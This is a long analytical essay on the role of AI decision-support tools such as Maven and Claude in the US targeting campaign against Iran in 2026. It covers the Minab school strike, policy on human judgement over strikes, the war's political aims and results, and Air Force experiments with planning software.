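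Claude, Anthropic's large language model, was connected to Maven through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which links such models to the rest of the system. Accounts of what it did in the war differ. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes it as a sophisticated interface that helps the other modules work together and does not itself recommend targets. In Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, a source close to Anthropic likewise said that the military used Claude extensively but that it did not draw up target lists. Klare (2026), however, writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can use Maven and Claude together to list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance.

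These accounts are compatible if Maven's other models find the targets and Claude answers questions about them. But the filtering argument also applies to answering questions, because a model that summarises a long intelligence file affects which facts an officer sees, even if it never nominates a target.

Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon when the war began. It refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. The military reportedly used Claude in the war to recommend targets to people, a use that neither of the disputed terms covered.

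### From a commander's request to a tasking order

Defense One, following Shashank Joshi of The Economist, divides the American targeting process into six stages. For each stage, the table adds what AI does and what people still do, according to the published accounts.

| Stage | Work that AI reportedly shortened | Work that people still did |
|---|---|---|
| A commander asks for options | No specific saving reported | Deciding what to ask for |
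| Intelligence staff build a target database and a "no-strike" list of places such as schools | Searching images and signals; suggesting, locating and ranking targets | Updating the records; confirming what a building is |
| A "weaponeer" matches targets with munitions | Listing and ranking the available weapons | Choosing among them |
| A lawyer advises the commander | No specific saving reported | Giving the advice; approving or refusing the target |
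| Planners turn the database into a war plan | Assembling target lists; drafting courses of action | Settling the plan |
| Operations staff write air tasking orders for the units | Some saving, but no published timings | Issuing and carrying out the orders |

Hvylya, a Ukrainian site that relays The Economist's reporting, credits Maven with speeding up every stage, while Defense One is confident about only some of them. Hvylya also reports that air tasking orders typically schedule missions two days ahead. Most planned strikes therefore still go through a two-day schedule, however fast the software ranks targets.

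A three-star commander usually approves a strike, or someone higher if the target is sensitive, according to a former official in the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). None of the accounts describes software approving a strike.

The change most relevant to strategic judgement was in the preparation of target lists. In earlier conflicts, staff could spend hours on a proposed list, partly to assess whether each target fitted the operation's objectives. Before the attack on Iran, Maven helped to condense much of this work into minutes, according to people familiar with a Pentagon review who spoke to Bloomberg, as reported in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Assessing whether a target fits the objectives is a small act of strategic judgement, and it is unclear whether staff still did this themselves and left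 the clerical work to Maven, or relied on its ranking of targets.

An article in War on the Rocks explains why it is hard to automate the decision whether to carry out a lawful strike. In British practice, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether to carry it out. The article gives the hypothetical example of a commander who is responsible for many deaths and whom the army can lawfully bomb, but who is also in contact with people exploring a ceasefire. A ranking of targets could take account of these secret talks only if the target database included them, and few people would know about them.

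Some of the time saved was in getting intelligence to aircrews rather than in choosing targets. Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, cites the head of US Air Force special operations, who said that AI had cut the time for intelligence to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A crew flying towards a missile battery benefits from hearing about it sooner, and this does not transfer any strategic decision from humans to AI.

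### Eighty-six seconds, or twenty-nine minutes

American officials published running totals of the targets U.S. forces had struck. The 13-day figure comes from U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), whose title uses the campaign's official name. Klare reports the 38-day figure from a White House account of 8 April.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
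| First 24 hours | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000 |
| First 13 days | About 6,000 | About 460 |
| First 38 days | Over 13,000 | About 340 |

Between day 14 and day 38, American forces struck an average of about 280 targets a day, little more than a quarter of the first day's total. One would expect this drop if the staff had prepared a large stock of targets in advance and struck many of them at once. On 11 March, Trump reportedly told Axios that there was "practically nothing left to target", but American forces went on to strike roughly 7,000 more. Klare says Maven can review the damage from one round of strikes and produce a new list within minutes, so the campaign was unlikely to stop for lack of targets.

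In a video that same day, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, CENTCOM head Admiral Brad Cooper said that AI tools can finish in seconds some work that once took hours or even days. He also said, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The two statements are consistent because the first is about how quickly software sifts data, which critics have often confused with how quickly people approve strikes.

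A thousand targets in 24 hours comes to one every 86 seconds, which the War on the Rocks article presents as the time available for each targeting decision. That would be right if a single team had reviewed every target, one after another, on the day of the strikes. More generally,

time per target = number of teams × time available ÷ number of targets.

Twenty teams working in parallel through those 24 hours would have had about 29 minutes for each target. If they had instead worked around the clock for three days beforehand, they would have had 86 minutes. The number of teams and the three days are guesses, but many targets were prepared in advance. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that the United States had developed plans and targets for a war with Iran over decades, and the Israeli military says Israel and the United States spent "thousands of hours" on their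 target lists. American staff also added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war, and would have had less time to review those.

If one commander had to approve 1,000 targets in three 12-hour days, he would have had about two minutes for each, however many teams of analysts worked under him. In practice he would probably have approved them in batches and relied on the reviewers' work. The 86-second figure is misleading as an estimate of the time analysts had for each target, but it may be close to the time available to a commander with the authority to refuse targets.

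The military has not published the numbers needed to settle this, including how many teams reviewed targets and how long they took. It also has not disclosed how many of the first thousand targets came from old lists, how many Maven suggested, and how many the reviewers rejected. CENTCOM may not have all these figures. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reports that a senior official boasted of AI's help in choosing targets for strikes in Iraq in February 2024, and that CENTCOM later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved.

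The figures on Maven's accuracy are old, and the software has changed a good deal since they were published. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather.

### The rules on human judgement

The U.S. Department of Defense's main written policy on autonomy in weapons was *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive it had reissued that January. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The word "appropriate" sets no minimum time for a review. The directive also excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". On a plain reading, this leaves out Maven, which recommends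 targets for separate weapons to strike.

Defense One nevertheless says Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets. In practice, the safeguard in the Iran war was therefore the ordinary targeting process, with its analysts, lawyers and approving commander, and its value depended on what they checked.

Since the strikes, the White House has pushed to deploy military AI faster, while the Senate has drafted limits on its use. On 5 June 2026, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to his memorandum as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week later Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth with concerns about any revision that would shorten testing or limit commanders' judgement. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would forbid the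 military to plan attacks with AI unless people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". That would extend the phrase from weapons to planning software such as Maven, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not specify what such judgement would involve.

### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, an American attack hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Munitions experts who reviewed video of the attack for the Washington Post identified a Tomahawk cruise missile. Iran does not have Tomahawks, although Trump suggested that Iran might have fired the missile.

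Counts of the dead at the Minab school differ. Iranian state media first reported at least 175, and Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave at least 165. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports the Minab prosecutor's final count of 156, from early April: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* carries Bloomberg's figure of more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The prosecutor's count is the most detailed, though it comes from a government at war with the United States.

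The school building had once belonged to an Iranian naval base. According to the Washington Post's analysis of satellite images, walls had separated it from the base since 2015, it had its own entrances by early 2016, and a play area was visible by 2017. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, each assigned to an office responsible for updating it, but the American record of this building didn't change. In March, according to Futurism, the New York Times reported a preliminary finding that CENTCOM officers had created the strike's coordinates from outdated DIA data.

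An analyst had recorded some of the changes as early as 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, The New Indian Express' summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the site and remained highly confident throughout that it was military.

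If all five reviewers rely on the same record, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the later reviews will add little except confidence. If each reviewer independently missed one error in five, only one error in 3,125 would get past all of them. An extra half-hour with the shared record would not have helped much, but a few minutes of ordinary internet searching might have, since even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school, according to Reuters.

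### What part AI played

Klare reports that officials initially blamed "human error in wartime", telling the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. He reports that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound would have been a fixed target from a list compiled over decades. Software that compared old and new satellite images could have detected the walls, but it is unclear whether anyone requested a comparison.

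Bloomberg later reported, however, that Pentagon investigators had found that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence and old imagery. Some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the error. After the strike, the company added tools to Maven for re-examining the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the matter said the tools had already found some anomalies.

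These findings can all be true. People failed to update the record, and others may have checked it less carefully because they trusted software to do a job that apparently nobody had built it to do. That would be an unusual form of automation bias, because the staff would have been relying on the software for a warning it never gave. It is still unclear whether Maven ranked the school as a target and whether anyone skipped a check because of it. Klare writes that, according to a preliminary CENTCOM assessment, the site was added to an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, but he also calls AI's role unclear. The American military had bombed the wrong buildings before it had such software, including the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

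A political decision created the time pressure. Officials told Bloomberg that talks with Iran had collapsed shortly before the war and that the administration had ordered an overwhelming opening assault, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* also reports. Staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets within days. The Pentagon had also cut staff whose job was to look for civilians. ProPublica reports that CENTCOM's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one before the command refilled "a handful" of posts for the Iran campaign. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site.

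Maven may still have affected that political decision by making it possible to strike a thousand targets on the first day at such short notice. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. If that is roughly right, an administration without Maven would have had to accept about a hundred targets or wait. AI could therefore have contributed to the deaths at Minab, even if no program ever processed the school's record, by giving leaders an option they would otherwise have lacked. The leaders still made the choice, and they could have ordered a smaller or later attack.

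### An unpublished investigation

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March. By mid-October, officials were saying it had been all but complete for several months, and Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. A Pentagon official said publicly that the investigation was still going on. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026) relayed an Atlantic article saying that the causes of the strike had still not been given. Most of what is known about AI's part therefore comes from anonymous officials describing an unpublished report.

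In September, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack on the school. The finding isn't binding, and the White House dismissed it.

Congress has pressed for more information, with little success so far. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a hearing on 16 September warned that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. In October, more than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth to ask about civilian deaths. The House committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final Minab report within 30 days of its completion, and the Senate's draft has a similar aim. Negotiators were still working on the combined bill in early December,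 according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that the Democrats, who won both chambers in November, have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon.

Lawmakers have had trouble seeing the war for themselves. The Atlantic reported that Hegseth had stopped Pentagon support for congressional visits to the region that he had not personally approved. The Pentagon refused to let Senator Chris Murphy visit CENTCOM's forward base in Qatar, and he asked how Congress could make decisions about funding a war it could not see.

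### Judgement before the operation: Midnight Hammer

Eight months before the war, the US military had attacked Iran in a very different way. On the night of 21 June 2025, in Operation Midnight Hammer, seven B-2 bombers flew from Missouri to Iran while others flew west as a decoy. In about 25 minutes, the seven bombers dropped 14 bombs, each weighing 30,000 pounds, on the nuclear sites at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired Tomahawk missiles at Isfahan.

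Burak Oktenli's *The Hour That Worked*, published by RUSI, treats the Fordow strike and the 2026 campaign as opposite models of command. Planners, not the pilots, decided whether to strike Fordow, which bomb to use and how many to drop, and they had time to consider these questions beforehand. Engineers had also tested the bomb for years against the kind of target it would hit. Oktenli distinguishes this from pre-delegation in the strict sense, because the crews had a script to follow and little discretion. In both arrangements, however, people exercise their judgement before the operation begins. In the 2026 campaign, he argues, compressing the targeting cycle to seconds removed the interval in which someone would have checked the age of the Minab data.

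He also raises a problem for allies. NATO members have long kept a "red card", the right of a national commander to refuse a strike that breaks his country's rules. To use it, he has to see the target, the intelligence and the legal grounds before the missile is launched. If the targeting process had no pause, he would still have the right but no time to use it.

Oktenli answers two objections. The first is that Midnight Hammer was an easier problem, with a few sites that intelligence agencies had watched for years. He agrees but replies that the school was not hard to identify and that no step required anyone to ask whether the old data was still accurate. The second, also true, is that no army can script every operation. He replies that he asks only for a fixed point, however fast the operation, where an inspector could later see who exercised authority and who confirmed the data.

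A more serious weakness in the comparison is that Minab was probably a scripted target too. On Albergotti's account, the compound was on a list prepared in advance, and human reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. That is much closer to Oktenli's preferred model than to a decision made in seconds. Early judgements can also become outdated. A planner who correctly identified a building as naval in 2012 would have been wrong about it by 2016, and such errors will be more common the longer the gap between decision and strike.

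The success of Midnight Hammer is weak evidence because the operation was so small. If one target in a thousand is a serious mistake, an operation against three sites has a 99.7 percent chance of including none, while a campaign against 13,000 targets would be expected to include 13. Either model of command would probably have achieved the clean record of June 2025.

Oktenli's demand for a compulsory check on the data is still sound despite these objections, and meeting it wouldn't require fighting the war slowly. If comparing each target with a current image and a public map took ten minutes, 20 analysts could have checked all 1,000 of the first day's targets in a little over eight hours.

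## The 2026 war with Iran: what the speed achieved politically

Even a faultless target list would not have settled what the United States wanted from bombing Iran. American leaders stated several aims, and by December 2026, nine months after the first strikes, they had obtained few of the things they had asked for.

### The aims and how they changed

*Tactical Success, Strategic Failure?* (Evans, 2026) collects the government's statements from the first six weeks of the war. On 28 February, the day the war began, President Trump said he was eliminating "imminent threats" to Americans. He also said that all he wanted was "freedom for the people" of Iran. In a video he told Iranians to take over their government once the bombing had finished. A Stimson Center assessment from late May lists the military aims he gave in the same video: to destroy Iran's missiles and missile industry, annihilate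 its navy, stop its allied militias from attacking American forces and keep Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon.

Hegseth's list of 2 March left out the militias and any change of government. Trump put the militias back within hours. On 6 March he demanded "UNCONDITIONAL SURRENDER", and on 7 March he said Iran had already surrendered, citing its president's apology to neighbouring countries for missile strikes on them. By 30 March Secretary of State Marco Rubio was asking only for "a significant reduction" in Iran's missile launchers. When the White House announced a two-week ceasefire on 8 April, it claimed that "from day one" it had wanted only to destroy Iran's missiles and drones, its navy and its arms industry.

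Soon after the war began, Washington's most urgent demand was to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf through which about a fifth of the world's oil passes. This was not an original aim of the war, because the strait was still open on 27 February and Iran stopped most traffic there only in response to the attack.

The military aims were fairly stable, and Hegseth's list of them was still on the Pentagon's website in late May. The statements differed mostly on what Iran's government should do once its missiles were gone, or whether it should survive.

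### From the April ceasefire to December

The April ceasefire did not settle who would control the strait or what would happen to Iran's uranium. Talks in Islamabad failed, the United States blockaded Iranian ports, and the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding only in mid-June. Shuker and Milburn (2026) write in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* that, under the memorandum, Washington would begin lifting the blockade, withdrawing forces, waiving sanctions and releasing frozen Iranian assets before talks on uranium, missiles or militias started.

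The memorandum lasted about three weeks. Iran attacked commercial ships, and American strikes resumed on 7 July, according to Small Wars Journal's *The First Great Compound War* (2026). In a letter to Congress three days later, Trump called the strikes "defensive" and "limited", but he kept American forces ready for whatever he thought necessary until Iran was no longer a threat. By 14 July he had reimposed the blockade. Shuker and Milburn's article, published that day, concludes that the war had ended on Iran's terms, which shows the risk of judging this war early.

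In August the US Treasury began a new sanctions campaign. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported on 23 November that talks had stalled and that the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring. Trump told American troops on 26 November that he was giving Iran "every chance to make a deal", according to World Israel News' *Trump says US can defeat Iran at will* (2026). Yet two weeks earlier he had claimed that Washington had already secured Iran's money and the strait, according to Abdalla's *Trump says US no longer needs Iran deal* (2026). On 1 December he said he was not looking for an agreement "in any way, shape or form" (transcript in RedState's *Trump's Message to Iran*, 2026).

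Iran's position hardened over the autumn. In September it offered to reopen the strait if the war, the blockade and oil sanctions ended and its assets were released, according to The Korea Times' *Iran says in 'intensive' negotiations with US to avert war* (2026). On 4 December its top security official, Mohsen Rezaei, insisted on seven conditions with "no exceptions". The new demands included compensation for war damage and the withdrawal of American forces from the area, according to Shafaq News' *Iran's Rezaei rejects concessions on Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

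### Results against aims

The best published inventories date from May and July, so they do not cover much of the later fighting. CBS News' *Live Updates* describes the situation in the strait on 4 December.

| Stated aim | What the United States and Israel achieved | What Iran still had |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy missiles and missile industry | Fewer missiles and launchers | Between 40 and 70 percent of its missiles, depending on the estimate |
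| Destroy the navy | 161 vessels and 90 percent of about 8,000 mines destroyed, by CENTCOM's count | Fast boats, coastal missiles and, on those figures, about 800 mines |
| Prevent a nuclear weapon | Enrichment sites out of use | Its enriched uranium; about a year from a bomb in May, as before the war |
| Change the regime | Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and many commanders killed | The same system under his son Mojtaba, whom most analysts consider more hard-line |
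| End the threat from allied militias | Militias weaker, largely because of earlier Israeli campaigns | Armed allies in Lebanon, Iraq and Yemen |
| Reopen the strait | Oil exports partly recovered | The ability to attack shipping: at least 19 vessels between 1 and 27 November |

Estimates of how many Iranian missiles and launchers survived vary widely. Stimson Center cites press reports of classified American assessments that about 70 percent of both missiles and mobile launchers survived. Shuker and Milburn estimate that the missile stockpile fell from about 2,500 to between 1,000 and 1,200, and usable launchers from about 480 to 100. The launcher estimates may differ because the higher one includes buried launchers that Iran could dig out, but neither source explains the gap. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) doubts that any reliable public estimate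 exists, and notes that Iran was still hitting several countries in July.

The nuclear aim is even harder to judge from the air. The Cipher Brief notes that a crater where an enrichment plant stood does not show whether Iran moved critical parts out first. Rubio himself said before the war that Iran was not enriching uranium, so the strikes of June 2025 probably did more than this campaign to idle the plants.

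Iran's leadership changed, though not as Trump had hoped. By mid-March, American intelligence agencies expected the regime to survive. The Contrarian's *War is Not the Answer* quotes the Washington Post's summary of their assessment, which was that the regime would be "weakened but more hard-line". Trump thus had a fairly accurate forecast within three weeks. In late March he began saying that the regime had in effect changed because so many of its leaders were dead.

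### Shipping, cost and endurance

While American forces were striking their first 1,000 targets, ship traffic through the strait fell within 24 hours to 81 percent below its 22 February level, according to Neda Bolourchi's article for the Modern War Institute. Four crude oil tankers passed through on 1 March, compared with a January average of 24 a day. Iran did this without defeating the US Navy, by making the passage look dangerous enough to keep shipowners, crews and insurers away.

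Faster targeting has little effect on a shipowner's decision whether to sail. Suppose one tanker in ten would have been hit on each passage, and American strikes cut this to one in a hundred. An owner who sent a ship through once a month would still face about one chance in nine of a hit within the year, and might well keep it in port. Shipowners care about the launchers that are left, and a campaign that destroys 90 percent of them can still leave enough to deter shipping.

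The remaining ones are also the hardest to find. Marc Gustafson, a former head of the White House Situation Room, and Justin Kosslyn, formerly of Google, explain why in CNA's *Iran is ending the dream of remote-controlled war*. Speed helps when surveillance drones spot a crew leaving a bunker, because they can alert a ship or aircraft that fires before the crew does. But Iran can launch its Shahed drones from the back of a pickup truck, without the detectable blast of a missile, and the country is larger than France, Germany, Britain and Italy combined.

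Iran had also organised its forces so that they didn't need fast decisions from Tehran. Shuker and Milburn trace this to a 2005 doctrine called mosaic defence, which spread command among many local units so that they could keep fighting after an attack killed their leaders. The doctrine pre-delegates decisions without AI. A coastal commander who already has his orders can wait a week for a tanker, and a faster OODA loop doesn't help his enemy while he waits.

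Iran used cheap weapons to exhaust expensive ones. Shuker and Milburn write that its drones and missiles cost thousands of dollars each, while the interceptors that stopped them cost millions. The Stimson Center reports that the United States used about half its stock of THAAD interceptors, up to 60 percent of its Patriots and a third of its Tomahawks. Replacing them will take at least three years. Producing target lists faster does not help, because the supply of missiles depends on factories.

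The last part of the contest was about who could withstand the damage longer. Iran struck Gulf states that hosted American forces. Saudi Arabia then refused to let the United States use its bases for Project Freedom, a plan to escort tankers through the strait, and Washington shelved the plan. American petrol rose from $2.98 a gallon before the war to $4.49 in mid-May. The Republicans lost the midterm elections in November, and Trump and Vice President JD Vance have acknowledged that the war probably contributed.

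Breaking Defense's *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (2026) argues that Washington had prepared thoroughly to destroy Iran's forces, while Iran fought a "war of disruption" for which the Americans had made little preparation. Iran changed the problem on the first day, as Goldfarb and Lindsay would have expected of a clever opponent. But it had been preparing since 2005, so it was hardly reacting to Maven.

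### Evans and Schmitt on the missing purpose

Writing in April, after the Islamabad talks had failed, Evans judges the war by Clausewitz's standard and argues that it never had a usable political purpose. He asks what Washington wanted Iran to do and how the bombing would make Iran do it. Destroying a navy does not answer this, because it is a military result and America's quarrel with Iran is political. He concludes that leaders who could not answer consistently in the opening days had not lost control of the war, because they "never had it".

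Evans's evidence is the dated list of public statements. It shows confusion in public, but it can't show what leaders had agreed in private. Presidents sometimes keep their aims vague in order to bargain, but that would have required a settled private aim, and the government's later conduct gives little sign of one. Evans also thought the ceasefire would probably collapse and the blockade was unlikely to change much. The ceasefire did collapse, though only after a further agreement in June. The blockade is still in dispute.

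In July, after the fighting had resumed, the law professor Michael Schmitt tested the campaign against six ideas from *On War* in Just Security's *Clausewitz on Operation Epic Fury* (2026). The most useful here concern the kind of war, the centre of gravity and the culminating point.

Clausewitz wanted a government to know, before it starts a war, whether it is fighting for limited gains or to overthrow the enemy. Schmitt thinks American forces were well suited to weakening Iran's military but unsuited to replacing its government, which would have required far larger forces and a plan for what came afterwards. An air strike had just killed Iran's leader, so the remaining leaders had good reason to believe that Washington wanted to remove them, and they fought on that assumption.

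The centre of gravity is what the enemy's power depends on, and where an attacker should direct his effort. It varies with the attacker's aim. If the aim was to stop Iran from building a bomb, it would have been the uranium, which nobody could reliably locate. If the aim was to change the regime, it would have been the system of government, which turned out not to depend on one man. An attacker who has not chosen between these aims spreads his strikes across both, and Schmitt believes this is why the campaign settled little despite destroying a great deal.

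The culminating point is the moment after which continuing to attack does the attacker more harm than good. To argue that the United States had passed it, Schmitt points out that Washington was negotiating for things it had in February, such as free passage through the strait. This part of his argument is weaker, because he does not say when the point came and allows that there may never have been one. He is in effect inferring the mistake from the bad result. If the blockade eventually forces Iran to accept terms, he will have been wrong that the United States had passed the point.

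Both men hold political leaders responsible. Schmitt, who also considers the war unlawful, praises the armed forces' skill but says those directing the war lacked the training to apply Clausewitz and the wisdom to listen to people who had that training.

### The case that the campaign worked

On 9 April Admiral Cooper said that Iran had suffered "a generational military defeat" and would be unable to conduct large operations beyond its borders for years. The loss of Iran's conventional navy and the low American death toll support his claim. By late May, 13 American service members had been killed, and the count of Iranian civilian deaths was above 1,700.

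Some defenders of the campaign think critics pay too much attention to speeches and the president's online posts, and that the choice of targets is a better guide to strategy. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, said on the Mitchell Institute's *Aerospace Advantage* podcast that there appeared to be "a coherent strategy" behind the strikes, whose aims included preventing an Iranian nuclear weapon and destroying the missile force.

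Others thought the bombing had succeeded and diplomacy was about to waste its gains. When the outline of a deal emerged in May, Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, said that everything the operation had accomplished "would be for naught", according to Kristol's *Trump's Iran War Was a Failure*. But Wicker's complaint supports much of Evans and Schmitt's argument. If the United States held a strong position after six weeks of bombing, it is hard to see why it had to accept terms that supporters of the war called a disaster.

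By December the administration was basing its case on the blockade rather than the air campaign. Rubio said on 2 December that Trump "sees no need for military action at this point in time", because economic pressure was working. World Israel News' *Rubio* (2026) reports sanctions on more than 250 people and organisations since August, inflation of about 86 percent and an exchange rate of more than three million rials to the dollar. CENTCOM says that it has turned back 163 vessels and that by 11 November the blockade had stopped over $30 billion of crude exports. A Wall Street Journal analysis found that about $1 billion of oil had got past the blockade, which contradicts Trump's claim that it is "100 percent effective".

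The economic damage is serious, but so far it has not softened Iran's demands. RedState, which is sympathetic to the campaign, suspects that Iran's rulers are eating well and may wait for the new Congress, or even for the 2028 election. If the blockade succeeds, it will be by turning ships around one at a time over many months, an old method that depends little on fast targeting.

### Three explanations

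Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, gives the most direct account of how speed affected the war's political direction. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), he says the targeting systems generate as many valuable targets as possible but do not address whether more and faster strikes lead to victory. He thinks leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were surprised when the war did not go as they expected. Despite its headline, the article reports that former officials said the software largely did what it was programmed to do.

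This is an informed opinion, and it could describe three quite different situations.

Software may have displaced strategic judgement, because leaders treated the list of targets as a substitute for the war's purpose. Officials reported totals and percentages of destroyed equipment at briefings, and Feldstein complains of an excessive focus on such outputs. According to Axios's sources, Cooper told the White House in July that the target list "had been mostly exhausted". The administration turned to sanctions the next month and has not returned to bombing on the scale of the spring, so the shortage of remaining targets might have influenced the course of the war.

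People kept changing the war's aim, often within a day, and stopped the bombing in April for talks. On 20 March the US government eased oil sanctions on Iran to hold down energy prices, which Evans says gave Iran about $14 billion. In late November Trump said he would "definitely" hit Pickaxe Mountain if he resumed strikes, and he had not resumed them. The mountain is an underground site near Natanz that international inspectors have never entered. By holding back a known target as a threat, Trump was still making the decision himself rather than following a target list. No published account describes an AI program proposing a war aim or advising against a ceasefire.

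The evidence that leaders kept their judgement and used it badly is much stronger. American planners had known for decades that Iran might close the Strait of Hormuz, yet officials familiar with the initial planning told reporters that the administration underestimated the danger. Leaders also seem to have assumed that killing Khamenei would bring down the regime, and had no backup plan when it did not. Both are ordinary human errors in judging an enemy's will. These accounts come mostly from critics who knew the outcome, but some of the evidence predates it, including the decades of warnings about Hormuz. This explanation leaves open why these leaders expected so little trouble from a war that their predecessors had avoided.

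Gustafson and Kosslyn, writing for CNA, suggest that fast, seemingly low-risk targeting made leaders more willing to start a war without a clear aim. Earlier planning for a war with Iran, they write, always concluded that success required ground troops and that Americans would die. AI then raised the prospect of fighting from a distance, and detailed targeting packages "could have given" decision-makers the impression of a quick, low-risk war. Trump did talk that way at first, predicting "four- to five-week" operations and calling the war a "little excursion". Maven also made the huge opening assault possible at short notice.

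No published record shows that anyone told Trump the war would be short because the targeting was fast, and he had other reasons for confidence. No Americans had died in the strikes of June 2025, and in January 2026 American forces had captured Venezuela's president in a single operation, which Trump still cites as a war won "in one day". The targeting was also expensive. The Pentagon put the war's cost at $29 billion by 12 May, or about $2.2 million for each of the 13,000 targets struck by early April, although the total also covers defence and other expenses.

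Poor judgement is therefore the best-supported explanation, and the lure of easy targeting plausibly explains the form it took. Both can be true, since a leader who overrates what bombing can achieve may do so partly because bombing has become so efficient. Displacement of human judgement is the least likely of the three explanations on present evidence.

### Earlier wars with the same gap

We cannot isolate the effect of AI from one war, because nobody can rerun February 2026 with the same president and enemy but without Maven, and too much else about the decision to fight was unusual.

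Older campaigns show that strikes can fall short of their intended results even without AI. In *Donald Trump's Ego-Driven "Excursion" Has Crashed Into Reality*, Krugman recalls that Allied air forces failed to stop Germany from launching V-1 and V-2 weapons in the Second World War, and that the 1991 coalition failed to stop Iraq's Scud missiles. O'Connor adds Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States had overwhelming firepower but less decisive results, and compares Cooper's exhausted target list with remarks by General Curtis LeMay about Korea and Donald Rumsfeld about Afghanistan. An earlier Stimson Center (2026) article argues that a century of strategic bombing has reliably made populations rally behind their governments, even ones they hated.

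Air campaigns have a mixed record of achieving political aims, and *Strategic Attack on Iran* (Schmitt, 2026) calls airpower "both essential and insufficient". *Early Lessons of Epic Fury* (Hadley, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) compares the operation with the air campaigns of 1991, 1999 and 2003. In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days and Serbian forces left Kosovo, although historians still argue about how much the bombing had to do with it. NATO had a specific demand, which the Serbian government could meet and still survive.

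The earlier failures also don't prove that AI made no difference this time, because leaders can make the same mistake for different reasons. The briefings that Trump received before 28 February would be better evidence. They could show how long he was told the war would last, what he was told about Hormuz, and whether either estimate was based on how quickly American forces could find targets. The Democrats take over Congress in January and could ask for the briefings.

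## Machine-written plans: the Air Force and Army War College tests

Nobody outside the Pentagon can compare the plans American staffs made with Maven for the war with Iran to those they would have made without it. The US Air Force set up such a comparison in 2025, using simulated wars in an office in downtown Las Vegas. In 2026 the Army War College gave language models the oral examination that its own students take. Both tested planning, which is closer to strategy than finding targets is, because a plan commits forces to one purpose over another.

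### Three sprints in Las Vegas

The Air Force experiments are called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each one, teams from private companies and a team of the Air Force's own programmers had about two weeks to build a planning tool, working next to the air battle managers who would use it. Air battle managers sit at radar screens and assign aircraft and weapons to tasks. The Air Force divides command into 52 kinds of decision, 13 of which belong to battle management, according to DefenseScoop. Each sprint focused on one of those 13 kinds of decision.

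| Sprint (2025) | Task | People | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | Working out which actions are possible and allowed against something the crew has found | Baseline | Crews with software decided seven times faster |
| DASH 2, July | Choosing the best available weapons for a target | 3 courses of action in about 16 minutes | 10 in about 8 seconds |
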